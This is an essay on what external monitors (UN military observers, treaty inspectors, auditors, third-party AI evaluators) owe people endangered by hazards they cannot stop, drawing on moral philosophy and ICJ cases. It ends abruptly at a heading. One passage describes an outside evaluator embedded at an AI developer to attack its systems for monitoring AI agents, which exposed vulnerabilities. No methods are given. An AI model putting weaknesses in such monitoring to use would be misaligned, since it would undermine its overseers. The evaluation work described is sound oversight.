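# Duties of external monitors who learn of serious hazards they lack authority to stop

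## What an external monitor is and what it might owe

An external monitor is a person or body that observes an actor from outside and has no power to command it. Examples include military observers, weapons inspectors, financial auditors and the outside organisations that test AI systems. Governments, companies and international bodies use monitors to get a reliable account of what an actor is doing. Occasionally a monitor learns of something that could kill people and that it cannot stop, which raises the ethical question of what it owes and to whom.

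In an invented case, two unarmed officers are observing a ceasefire. On patrol they drive past an army depot with its doors open and see artillery shells stacked to the roof, some in split crates, and a cooking fire a few metres away. A village market is on the other side of the wall. The officers have no authority to enter or close the depot or to seize the shells, and the sentry is waving them on.

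The shells are a *hazard*, a condition or activity that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Other examples are a militia's arms cache and the neglected store of ammonium nitrate that exploded in the port of Beirut in 2020. The army is the *party in control*, meaning whoever can remove or reduce the hazard. In other cases this is an armed group or a company. The officers work under a *mandate*, the document that sets out what a monitor must, may and may not do. For a UN peacekeeping mission the mandate is a Security Council resolution, and for an outside evaluator of AI systems it is usually a contract.

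Observers' mandates have always emphasised observing and reporting. White (2012), in *The Use of Weapons in Peace Operations*, traces the role to the late 1940s, when the UN sent small unarmed teams to Indonesia, Kashmir and Palestine to give the Security Council reliable facts. The United Nations (2017) guidelines for military observers still treat observing, monitoring and reporting as the core of the job, and add verification, negotiation and liaison. Observers may work with UN mine-action staff to report explosive hazards that impede the mission's mandate. They may also have to report impending threats to civilians. These tasks do not include seizing or closing a depot.

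The daily report form in the United Nations' *UNMO Report Templates* (2025) has a box for any significant incident or observation and, directly below it, a box for action taken. The two officers could fill in the incident box in a minute, but the action box would be harder.

### Control, authority and influence

People who call a monitor powerless may mean that it lacks *control*, the ability to stop the hazard; *authority*, the entitlement to stop it; or *influence*, the ability to make others act.

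The officers have neither control nor authority over the depot. If the sentry fell asleep, they could put out the fire and padlock the doors, and for that night they would have control without authority. Peacekeepers can have authority without control. Since the early 2000s, most UN mandates have authorised force to protect civilians under imminent threat of physical violence, but a commander with such a mandate may have too few soldiers to protect them. As The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Peacekeeping* explains, the authorisation is not an obligation, and commanders on the spot weigh the means they have and the danger to their own troops.

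Most monitors have at least some influence. Observers negotiate with local commanders, and their reports reach the head of the mission's military component. Outside evaluators of AI have influence too. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, placed one of its staff at the AI company Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR could not order Anthropic to fix them, but it could show the engineers where they were.

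Influence also varies, and using it can reduce it. Officers who shout at the sentry will probably have less influence at that gate tomorrow. An evaluator that loses its access to a developer (a company that trains an AI model and controls its release) loses most of its influence inside the company, though it may gain some with journalists or legislators. People who defend a monitor by saying "there was nothing we could do" usually mean that it had no control or no authority. A monitor can lack both and still have enough influence to get the shells moved with a phone call.

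### Reporting, warning and escalating

To *report* is to pass the finding to one's own superiors or to the party in control. UN observers do this routinely. The 2017 guidelines suggest that they send higher headquarters a daily situation report, a patrol report within about two hours of the patrol's return, and an immediate flash report on anything urgent. The UN force commander in Rwanda was reporting in this sense when he cabled New York about arms caches in January 1994. Reporting to superiors is usually the easiest step for a monitor, since it is already part of the mandate, and its main drawback is the delay while the superiors decide. Telling the party in control is riskier. The army could clear the depot that afternoon, which headquarters cannot do, but it would also learn what the officers had seen, and it could move the shells somewhere less visible or turn back the next patrol.

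To *warn* is to tell the people who may be harmed. The market traders cannot make the shells safe but can stay away, so a warning reduces the harm without removing the hazard. Warning can also be riskier for the monitor than reporting. If the officers go from stall to stall, the army may conclude that they have taken sides. According to the UN's guidelines, observers are able to work largely because of their standing as "unarmed neutrals", and they are vulnerable to harassment, attack and hostage-taking. A false alarm also harms the traders, who lose a day's income and may ignore the next warning.

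To *escalate* is to take the finding to a higher or outside body after a report has failed. Charnock and colleagues list the possible recipients for an evaluator working inside an AI developer: a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board of directors, or a government body. Telling the senior employee is still reporting to the party in control, so escalation begins with the board. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address.

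An AI evaluator who escalates a concern mainly risks losing future work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model, and that this may pressure them to avoid unwelcome findings or disclosures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that researchers who probe models without an invitation also risk losing access, and that some may face legal threats.

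Going public warns the people in danger and escalates the matter to every outside body at the same time, and it is the hardest act to undo.

### Kinds of duty

Moral philosophers distinguish a *negative duty* not to harm, such as the duty not to push a child into a pond, from a *positive duty* to help, such as the duty to rescue a child who has fallen in. Many people think negative duties are stricter, and that positive duties weaken as helping requires more sacrifice.

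The officers did not stack the shells, so any duty they have to the villagers seems at first to be a duty to help. But suppose the traders reopened the market because they see white UN vehicles pass every morning and assume the area is safe. The officers' silence then starts to look like part of what puts the traders in danger, and the negative duty becomes relevant. The problem is more acute for auditors, because outsiders invest in a company on the strength of the auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors undertake to give only reasonable assurance. A monitor can therefore mislead people who rely on it for more than it promised. Whether it is then responsible for their mistake probably depends on whether it knew of the mistake and could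 easily have corrected it.

A duty can also be what philosophers call *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but stronger reasons can outweigh it. US intelligence agencies have such a duty under *Duty to Warn*, a rule the Director of National Intelligence signed in July 2015. An agency that acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever protects the victim. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), says the principle is at least several decades old and does not bind in all circumstances.

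The exceptions to the duty differ in kind. An agency may waive it if the victim already knows of the threat, because a warning would then achieve little. It may also waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or methods. Only in this second case is the duty outweighed, since the warning might well save a life. The agency must record its justification in either case, as one would expect with a pro tanto duty, because a person who sets one aside still has to explain why.

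The same directive shows how moral and legal duties can differ. It binds the agencies but creates no right enforceable in court, so the family of a man whom an agency failed to warn may have a strong moral complaint but no legal claim under the directive. A monitor can also have a legal duty to stay silent about a hazard that it has strong moral reasons to disclose. This duty can arise from a *confidentiality undertaking*, which is a promise, often contractual, not to pass on what one learns as a monitor.

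### Five kinds of monitor

How much a monitor stands to lose by any of the three acts depends a good deal on who chose it and who pays it. The table compares the usual arrangements, though every row has exceptions.

| Monitor | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed military observers and peacekeepers | The UN, from personnel whom states offer, normally with the host state's consent | Home states pay observers' salaries and the UN an allowance; UN members fund the mission | Troops, weapons, explosive hazards and the situation of civilians, as far as patrols can reach | Observers watch, verify, negotiate and report; armed peacekeepers may in many missions use force to protect civilians |
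| Treaty inspectors | The treaty's inspection body | The states that belong to it | Sites and materials that the treaty covers, sometimes without notice | Inspect, measure and report to the inspection body |
| Intelligence services that learn of a threat | Their own government | Their own government | Whatever they collect, mostly in secret | In the US, warn the intended victim or the victim's protectors, unless a waiver applies |
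| Financial auditors | Usually the audited company | The audited company | Accounts and internal controls, much of it confidential | Give an opinion on the company's statements |
| Third-party evaluators of AI | Usually the developer, by granting access | Philanthropists and developers; governments fund public institutes | Mostly the model, through an external interface; in a few recent cases internal systems and staff | Test, recommend, and publish what the contract allows |

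An intelligence service does not depend on the people it watches, who did not invite it and cannot dismiss it, so when it hesitates to warn someone, it is usually to protect its sources. UN military observers depend on the watched party for consent, but not for money. According to the *UN Guide for military observers* (2017), their home countries pay their basic salaries and the UN adds a subsistence allowance. The Government of Canada's *United Nations Military Observers* explains that an observer normally works with a colleague from another country, and that these mixed teams help observers stay neutral.

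Auditors depend for their income on the companies they audit. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in scandal, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor in that position who raises the alarm puts $52 million at risk. AI evaluators often depend on developers for access as well as income. Most countries require companies to have their accounts audited, but an AI developer can often refuse access to all outside evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that third-party evaluators need both access to the models and the developers' permission to assess them.

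### How a monitor differs from a whistleblower

An employee who reports on an employer may face the same hazard and the same three acts, but the employee came across the danger while doing some other job, for a firm that expects loyalty, and many colleagues see disclosing it outside the firm as betrayal. The monitor was sent to look for hazards, so reporting them through the channels in its mandate is part of its job, and it may owe its loyalty to people outside the firm. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing treats duties to the public and investors as superseding obligations to the client. But the monitor usually knows less than the employee. It sees only what its access allows, for as long as the access lasts, and may not know how long the split crates have been there.

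Staff and outside researchers also differ in their legal protections. Governments can protect staff who take concerns to an agency, and Brundage and colleagues regard such protection as a complement to outside audits. Outside researchers have had to ask for protection. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a legal safe harbour for independent evaluation of AI.

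Some people are both employee and monitor. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. These employees did a monitor's job while exposed to pressure from the company they were monitoring, which is a good reason to insist on the word "external".

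The people who work for an external monitor still have bosses. The officers outside the depot answer to the mission's chief military observer for their work and to their home army for pay and promotion. If headquarters ignores their flash report and they consider warning the traders themselves, their position is much like that of a whistleblower in a firm. What the UN owes the village may differ from what each of the two officers owes it.

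## Whether an observer without control owes anything

One answer to the question of what the two officers owe the market traders is "nothing". The officers did not stack the shells and cannot move them. The army stacked them and could move them tomorrow, so the traders should look to the army. Set out as an argument, this denial runs as follows:

1. The monitor did nothing to create or worsen the hazard.
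2. The monitor cannot remove the hazard, so it cannot help the people in danger.
3. The monitor has taken on no responsibility for those people. It agreed only to observe.
4. Anyone who has not contributed to a danger, cannot help with it and has taken on no responsibility for its possible victims owes those victims nothing.
5. So the monitor owes the people in danger nothing, and the party in control bears all the responsibility.

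Few people would dispute the general principle in line 4, so a critic has to attack one of the three claims about the monitor. Someone who denies that the monitor has a duty can make the denial stronger, though, by granting that the monitor could help but claiming that nobody owes help to strangers. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Help and beneficence* (2020) describes a minimal position of this kind, on which helping is always praiseworthy but morally required only towards people with whom we have a special relationship. Ryan Davis's *The Strength and Scope of Duty* (2024) defends a version in which nobody has an obligation to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken on that obligation. It also argues against treating moral intuitions on the matter as evidence, which would rule out objecting that driving past the depot feels monstrous.

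Whether or not the monitor can help, the stronger denial now depends on the monitor not having volunteered for anything relevant. This is more plausible for a lost lorry driver than for an inspector.

### The argument from rescue

The best-known argument for a duty to help strangers is in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written in November 1971, when some nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a passer-by ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with the child's death. T. M. Scanlon later defended a similar *Rescue Principle*, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when one can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

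The passer-by at the pond carries out the whole rescue, which the officers at the depot cannot do. But the argument can make do with less:

1. It is wrong not to help prevent serious harm when one can do so at modest cost.
2. Information that lets people avoid a hazard, or prompts someone to remove it, helps to prevent harm.
3. The monitor has such information and can pass it on at modest cost.
4. So the monitor ought to pass it on, even though it cannot remove the hazard.

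Anyone who accepts this rejects the denial's inference that an observer who cannot remove a hazard cannot help. Lack of control excuses the officers from putting out the cooking fire, but not from mentioning it.

Philosophers have treated information as a form of help in other settings. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to withhold information out of mere indifference when it would save someone a great deal of time and effort in a life's project, even if that person is not in desperate need. In a 2002 review of *What We Owe to Each Other*, Liao objects that this goes too far, since a rich man who could easily buy a stranger his dream yacht surely has no duty to do so. Liao does accept a duty to help people obtain what every good life needs, such as food and water, and safety from explosions presumably counts too. In medical ethics, Madison Kilbride has argued that patients have a duty to warn relatives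 about genetic findings on which the relatives could act. Liao and MacKenzie (2018) report in *Genetic Information, the Principle of Rescue, and Special Obligations* that she does not base this duty on special obligations to family. Even Singer's case for helping people far away depends partly on observers. He points out that experts stationed in famine areas can direct a donor's money almost as well as the donor could direct it next door.

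David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, thinks that Singer extends the duty to rescue a drowning child too far. Miller accepts a strict duty of rescue but limits it, in normal cases, to people who are physically close to the victim. Closeness matters to him partly because it usually means that only this rescuer can act in time, and partly because the two people meet face to face. He allows exceptions, such as a drone operator who spots someone in danger through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. An analyst who monitors a site by satellite is in much the same position. The two officers are close enough to meet Miller's narrow test, provided that no one else can help.

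Miller also describes a person who cannot swim, sharing a beach with a strong swimmer who is complacently watching a bather struggle. He thinks the non-swimmer may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. Miller uses the example to show that others may enforce the duty of rescue, but it also resembles a monitor's situation, because the non-swimmer cannot carry out the rescue yet can still do something useful. It would be odd if he were permitted to threaten the camera but also free to go home without saying anything.

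The main advantage of the rescue argument is that it covers anybody who happens to see the shells, but it less easily explains why an inspector should owe more than a lorry driver. An inspector ought to look behind the crates, write down what is there and come back to check. Miller holds that nobody has a prior duty to go where a rescue may be needed, and that someone who deliberately avoids such places shows a bad character but wrongs no one. On that account, an inspector who took care never to look behind the crates would wrong no one. The argument also fails when a warning would prevent nothing, as when the traders have known about the shells for years and have nowhere else to sell.

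### The argument from role and reliance

The inspector's extra duties could come from the job, and from what other people do because someone holds it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives the most general account of how such duties arise. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes him as holding that people acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to their choices or dependent on them. He applies this to doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose clients are vulnerable to their decisions. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that these responsibilities extend beyond the people we have made promises to or have contracts with. So the lack of a contract between the traders and the inspector does not settle whether the inspector owes them anything.

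Applied to monitors, the argument goes like this:

1. People near a hazard take fewer precautions because they believe that a monitor is watching and would speak up.
2. The monitor knows this, or easily could, and has accepted the job that leads people to believe it.
3. Someone who knowingly lets others depend on him in this way must protect them to the extent of that dependence, or put an end to it.
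4. So the monitor must tell them about the hazard, or make clear that its silence is no guarantee of safety.

The denial fails here because it assumes that the monitor has taken on no responsibility for the people in danger. A defender may answer that the inspector agreed to count shells, and that the traders have misunderstood her job. Donohue (2024), in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, proposes a duty to take reasonable care that other people do not form or keep false beliefs because of what we do, say or leave unsaid. He compares it to a householder's duty of care. Just as a householder is not responsible for every accident in the driveway, an inspector is not responsible for every foolish conclusion someone draws from her car, only for the mistakes she could reasonably be expected to notice.

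The monitor can therefore reduce this duty by correcting the false belief. The officers could put up a notice in the market saying that they watch troop movements and do not check ammunition. If they did so before they saw the shells, that would probably answer most complaints about reliance. Putting it up afterwards without mentioning the shells would be an evasion. The traders would no longer be relying on the officers, but the rescue argument would still apply, because the officers would know that the traders were still in danger.

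Reliance adds a separate ground for a duty only where the monitor's presence has made people less careful than they would otherwise have been. It cannot explain what an accidental observer owes, since nobody relies on him, or what is owed by a monitor who works in secret or whom the villagers take for a spy. Goodin's principle is broad enough that it could cover the accidental observer, since the traders are vulnerable to his choice whether or not they know he exists. But his duty would then rest entirely on the traders' need and his ability to help, which makes it a duty of rescue.

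### The argument from complicity

A harsher view is that the silent monitor has a share in the wrong itself:

1. The party in control is doing serious wrong by leaving people exposed to the hazard.
2. The monitor's silent presence gives that wrong cover, for instance because the army can mention the inspections whenever someone asks whether the depot is safe.
3. It is wrong to go on knowingly giving cover to a serious wrong when one could stop at reasonable cost.
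4. So the monitor must stop giving cover, by speaking or by leaving.

The argument from complicity rejects the claim that the monitor did nothing to create or worsen the hazard. In the ethics of whistleblowing, the standard theory, which the philosopher Richard De George helped to develop, justifies disclosure by the harm it prevents. Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that this theory does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. He suggests that their obligation derives "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*). He tested his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster, too late to save the crew. Under the standard theory, Boisjoly's obligation to testify would have to rest on protecting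 future crews, while under Davis's it can rest on his own part in the project. *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot 2019) also bases civil servants' obligation to disclose government wrongdoing on complicity.

Davis says whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". An auditor who has signed a company's accounts is involved in this sense, but two officers driving past a depot are not. The officers are complicit only if silence alone can be enough, and the usual theories of complicity do not obviously allow that. Some philosophers hold that an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong. Others require intentional participation, and Donohue places Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account among these. A getaway driver meets both conditions. Donohue contrasts the driver with a company director who knows of serious wrongdoing and does not tell the board, the regulators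 or the press. The director's silence may have changed nothing, and he may have had no plan to assist anyone, yet he seems complicit.

Donohue explains that the director's seat on the board gave him a duty to speak, and that failing in this duty makes him complicit. That may well be right, but then complicity cannot be the source of the duty, because we have to know that the director ought to have spoken before we can call him complicit. For a monitor, Donohue's account therefore rests on the duties of the role. The complicity argument has independent force where the monitor's presence helps the wrongdoer, as when the army uses the inspections to turn away complaints.

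There may also be no wrongdoer. If a flood weakened the depot floor last night and the commander has not heard, the officers who notice it are not accomplices to any wrong, yet they plainly ought to tell him. Resignation is a further difficulty, since an inspector who quietly resigns stops lending the army credibility without making the traders any safer.

### A passer-by and an inspector at the same depot

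The differences between the arguments are clearer if we imagine different people visiting the same depot. A lost lorry driver who stops to ask the sentry for directions has no role there, the traders do not know he exists, and the army cannot use his visit as cover. Only the rescue argument applies to him, and it requires little more than a phone call or a word with the nearest stallholder.

Ryan Davis's kind of denial fits the driver best, because the driver has not volunteered for anything. Someone who takes that view can still think badly of a driver who saves himself two minutes and then hears the explosion behind him. Miller notes that some philosophers, including Judith Thomson, would call it morally reprehensible to ignore a child drowning in a pond while denying that the child has a right to rescue. But they can't claim that the driver *wronged* anybody. That seems a serious drawback,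 though it will not move a philosopher who distrusts intuitions about such cases.

An inspector whom a ceasefire commission sends to the depot every month is in a different position from the driver. The traders recognise her car and have started to let their children play by the wall. The commander mentions her visits when people complain about the depot. All three arguments apply to her, and her role also requires her to look behind the crates, keep a record and return.

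Ryan Davis's minimalism gives the monitor much less protection, since she took the job freely. A minimalist could fairly reply that she volunteered to report to the commission, not to look after the traders, but this concedes that she must report. The remaining dispute is whether she must also warn the traders if her report achieves nothing. Showing that she must requires either the rescue argument or the fact that the traders rely on her.

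### Ten inspectors who all know

Suppose the commission sends ten inspectors and all of them see the fire. Each may think that one of the others will deal with it. Singer regards this as an excuse for inactivity. He argues that a person is no less obliged to pull the child out of the pond because others nearby have noticed the child and are doing nothing. He does think that what others have done matters, because it changes how much help people still need. If one inspector has already told the commander and the traders, the other nine may have nothing left to add.

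Miller gives more weight to the number of possible rescuers. When several people could carry out a rescue, he says the duty belongs at first to the whole group, whose members must divide it fairly, for instance by drawing straws. If the others refuse, a willing member has a strong reason to step in and may have what Miller calls a humanitarian duty to do so. But the victims cannot demand this of her as a matter of justice, and the people who refused are the ones who wronged them.

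The disagreement between Singer and Miller is serious when rescues demand a lot of the rescuer, as when five bathers are drowning and only one swimmer is willing to go in. It matters much less for information, because one phone call can serve the whole market. On either view, each inspector has to find out whether anyone has made the call. If nobody asks and nobody calls, all ten have failed, however common such inaction may be among bystanders. Repeating a report is also less wasteful than jumping in after a child who has already been saved, since headquarters may take two independent accounts more seriously than one.

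### Where the duty stops

A monitor that must report everything that might prevent harm, including a leaking roof, a sentry's rusty rifle and an unlit road, may never do anything else. Singer accepts that his principle is very demanding, and thinks that with so much preventable suffering in the world, people ought to be working full time to relieve it. Scanlon's version avoids demanding unlimited sacrifice by taking account of what a person has already done for others. Miller's is limited instead by how seldom people are physically close to someone who needs rescuing.

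Monitors come across hazards more often than most people because finding them is often part of the job, but the duty is limited in three ways. It covers only serious harm, so the inspector can leave the rusty rifle to the army. Telling people usually demands little compared with giving away half one's income. And when telling is dangerous, the danger weakens the duty. Miller says that the burden on a rescuer must be significantly less than the harm to the victim, and doubts that anyone can be much more precise. An unarmed observer whom soldiers have threatened with death does not have to walk into the market the same afternoon, though he may still owe headquarters a report. How sure a monitor must be before speaking is a separate question.

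Handing over the information does not always end the inspector's duty. If the commander does nothing, the traders are in the same danger as before and she still knows it. Under the rescue argument, she must then tell someone else, as long as that is likely to help and the burden on her is bearable. A lorry driver who has told the police can reasonably assume that they will deal with the hazard, but the inspector will see the crates again when she returns next month.

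### The army's right to run its own depot

Some people will object that an outsider has no right to interfere, because the depot belongs to the army, the state is responsible for its citizens' safety, and observers who give villagers safety advice are taking over part of the government's work.

Reporting the hazard to the army hardly interferes with its authority, since the commander remains free to decide what to do. Warning the traders is more delicate, but the army's authority over its shells does not obviously include authority over where people trade or what they may know when they decide. The inspector gives the traders a reason to consider closing the market without ordering them to close it.

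*What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) offers a reason for states to have this authority. It treats national boundaries as a way of dividing up duties that everyone has towards everyone, because people are protected more effectively if each state looks after its own citizens. On this view, others still have a duty to assist people without a protector, such as refugees. That duty may extend to the people on the other side of the wall when an army knowingly leaves split crates beside a fire, since the army is not protecting them for the moment.

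In Miller's example, a man sees a bather in trouble and alerts the lifeguard, who says he will look into it once he has finished his beer and sandwich. The man swims out himself. He was right to go to the lifeguard first, because the rescue was the lifeguard's job, and right to stop waiting once it was clear that the lifeguard would not act in time. For the same reasons, a monitor should start with the party in control when there is time, and go further if nothing happens. The comparison is imperfect because the party in control, unlike the lifeguard, may have created the danger and may be able to shut the monitor out.

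The objection is strongest against disclosure that does more than protect people. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) describes the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as "political vigilantism", which crosses the boundaries around secrets to challenge the allocation or use of power. She thinks it can still be justified, within limits, when it exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An inspector who tells traders to keep clear of a wall makes no such challenge, but she would if she published the depot's full inventory to embarrass the government, and she would then need a stronger justification than the fire.

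### An inspector who has promised secrecy

Suppose, finally, that the army let the inspector in only after she signed a promise to discuss what she sees with no one but the army and the commission. She can still report to both, and either might get the fire put out. The promise matters only once both have done nothing and she is considering whether to tell the traders.

Her promise affects the three arguments differently. It weakens the rescue argument because helping would now mean breaking her word. It also weakens the reliance argument if the traders know about the promise, since they then have less reason to take her silence as a sign of safety. If they do not know, they are relying on someone who has promised not to warn them. The complicity charge becomes more serious because the commander can cite her inspections knowing that she has agreed not to contradict him in public.

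A promise of this kind has moral weight. The officer opened the gate because of her signature. Liao commends Scanlon's argument that the obligation to keep a promise need not depend on a social practice of promising. If Scanlon is right, breaking one's word can wrong the person who trusted it even where it does no damage to promising in general. At the depot it could do that damage too, because the army may refuse to admit another inspector, and then nobody from outside will notice the next fire.

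Singer's principle leaves room for promises, because he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can excuse a person from helping. The strong version of the principle excuses someone only when the sacrifice is comparable in importance to the harm, while the moderate version excuses anyone who would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Teaching notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a passer-by who would have to break a promise to meet someone in order to save a drowning child. If keeping such a promise is morally significant, the moderate version lets him keep his appointment while the child drowns. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the strong version gives the better answer for promises. The inspector has to compare the importance of her promise with that of what may happen to the traders.

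It matters in that comparison that the traders, who bear the risk, had no part in the secrecy agreement between the army and the inspector. If the traders have a claim to be told, the army and the inspector cannot cancel it by signing a form. Miller observes that a rescuer who is busy saving one victim does no wrong if he cannot save another, but that he may not handcuff himself to a tree to avoid the trouble of a rescue. A monitor who promised secrecy to avoid ever having to warn anyone would be doing something similar. The inspector, however, signed because she would not have been let through the gate otherwise, and the traders may be safer on the whole because inspectors make such promises.

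The inspector should probably keep her promise of secrecy when the hazard is minor, or when it is serious but the army or the commission may still act in time. It is hard to believe that the promise still binds her when both have had their chance to act, people are likely to die and a warning could save them. Even then, the army has a legitimate interest in hiding how many shells it has and where it keeps them. She can respect most of that interest, while breaking the letter of her promise, by telling the traders to stay away from the wall without telling them what is behind it.

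## What the law asks of an observer

Two officers who drove away from the depot without saying anything might do serious wrong and still break no law, depending partly on the country.

Under the common law, which England, most of the United States and many former British colonies follow, a stranger has no general duty to rescue anyone. A man who stands by a pond with a rope and watches a stranger's child drown commits no crime and owes the parents nothing. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, so a parent must help a child and a railway must help its passengers. Someone who created the danger, or who began a rescue and left the victim worse off, usually has to act too. A few American courts have extended the special-relationship exception to protect people outside the relationship, most famously in *Tarasoff*, a California case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened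 a woman.

The lost lorry driver has no duty under these rules. The monthly inspector might have one, because a court could treat the traders' reliance on her as a special relationship, though it might well accept that she had agreed only to count shells.

France, Germany and many other countries punish failure to assist. The French penal code makes it an offence to deliberately leave a person in danger when one could help, or get someone else to help, without risk to oneself or others. The offence therefore covers people who cannot carry out a rescue themselves but can phone for help. The danger must be present, so the offence would apply more clearly to split crates beside a cooking fire than to split crates alone.

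Military observers would seldom face a local court under either system. The UN classes them as experts on mission, which gives them immunity for what they do in the course of their work unless the Secretary-General waives it. The rules for the bodies that send them, such as states and the UN, come mainly from international law.

### A minefield in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed into the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Minesweepers had cleared the route in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. One destroyer struck a mine, and the second struck another while towing the first. The explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42.

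Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. The ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) records that the judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, although nobody could show who had laid the mines. Albania had only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain failed to prove that Albania had arranged for Yugoslav ships to lay them. The judges relied on Albania's knowledge of the minefield.

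The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) required circumstantial evidence that left no reasonable doubt that Albania knew of the mines, and their presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself. Albania had been watching the strait so closely that in May 1946 it fired towards British cruisers. When Britain later found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines. The minelayers must have worked for at least two hours close to the shore, within view of Albanian look-out posts. The court sent experts to the site, and on a moonless night they could both see and hear a blacked-out motor ship from one of the posts.

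Albania's lawyer accepted that a state would be responsible if it knew of the mines in time to give a warning and gave none. The judges said Albania should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. They allowed that a general notice might have been impossible if someone had laid the mines only the night before. But a look-out post reported the warships at about one o'clock, and the Albanian authorities made no attempt to warn them before the first explosion, shortly before three.

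The judges based the duty to notify and warn on three grounds: "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania was responsible because it knew about a hazard and said nothing, which is close to the position of the two officers. But Albania also controlled the waters, and the third ground applies only to a state with such control. Humanity is the only ground that could plainly cover an outsider at an ammunition depot, and the judges did not say whether it would have been enough by itself.

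Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's clearly expressed wishes and cut 22 mines. Britain defended this partly as self-help, saying it feared someone would remove the evidence. The court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, though it treated Albania's own failures as extenuating circumstances. The ruling gives little support to officers who are thinking of padlocking the depot themselves, since Britain was not entitled to go in and remove even a hazard that had already killed 45 people.

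### Serbia and the duty to prevent genocide

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed at least 7,000 Muslim men and boys. Bosnia had already brought a case against the state that is now Serbia. In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it, but found that Serbia had violated its separate duty to prevent it.

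Under paragraph 431 of the judgment, this duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state need not be certain that genocide will occur. If it has means likely to deter the people preparing the genocide, it must use them as far as circumstances permit.

Under paragraph 430, a state must use all means reasonably available to it, but it can meet this duty even if the harm occurs. Lawyers call this kind of duty *due diligence*. How much a state must do varies with its capacity to influence the people responsible, which depends on how far away it is, its political and other links with them, and what international law permits it to do.

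The test for the duty to prevent genocide does not require control. Judges ask whether a state had *effective control* over an operation to decide a different question, whether the killing counts as the state's own act. If the duty to prevent also required effective control, it would bind only states already responsible for the genocide itself, and would add very little. The duty matters most for a state that can pressure the killers without commanding them.

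A state also cannot avoid responsibility by proving that its efforts would have failed. The judges thought this would be hard to prove anyway, and pointed out that several states acting together might succeed where one could not. Similarly, the commander at the depot might ignore a phone call from one inspector but not calls from all ten.

Serbia had close political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serbs. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to arrange access for the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross. Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, but it could not show that it had taken any steps to prevent the killing.

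When the judges considered compensation, they did ask whether Serbian action would have succeeded. Nobody had proved that it would have, so they awarded Bosnia no money, only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law.

The duty is limited in two ways. The judges were interpreting the Genocide Convention and declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent other wrongs. A state is also responsible only if the genocide takes place, so a government that ignores a serious risk commits no breach if no genocide follows. Such a government still seems morally at fault. Most people would blame two officers who said nothing about the fire, even if it later went out by itself.

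Nollkaemper (2015), in *'Failures to protect' in international law*, doubts that influence is a workable test. He finds the judgment ambiguous because in one passage influence seems to determine which states have the duty, while in another every party to the convention has it and influence affects only how much each must do. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* takes the wider view that all parties owe a continuing duty of vigilance. Nollkaemper objects that countries such as the United States, Russia and China have political links with so many governments that it is hard to single out one state for blame, and each can easily blame the others. He also doubts that states accept so broad a duty, because there appear to be no legal claims of this kind.

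### The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica

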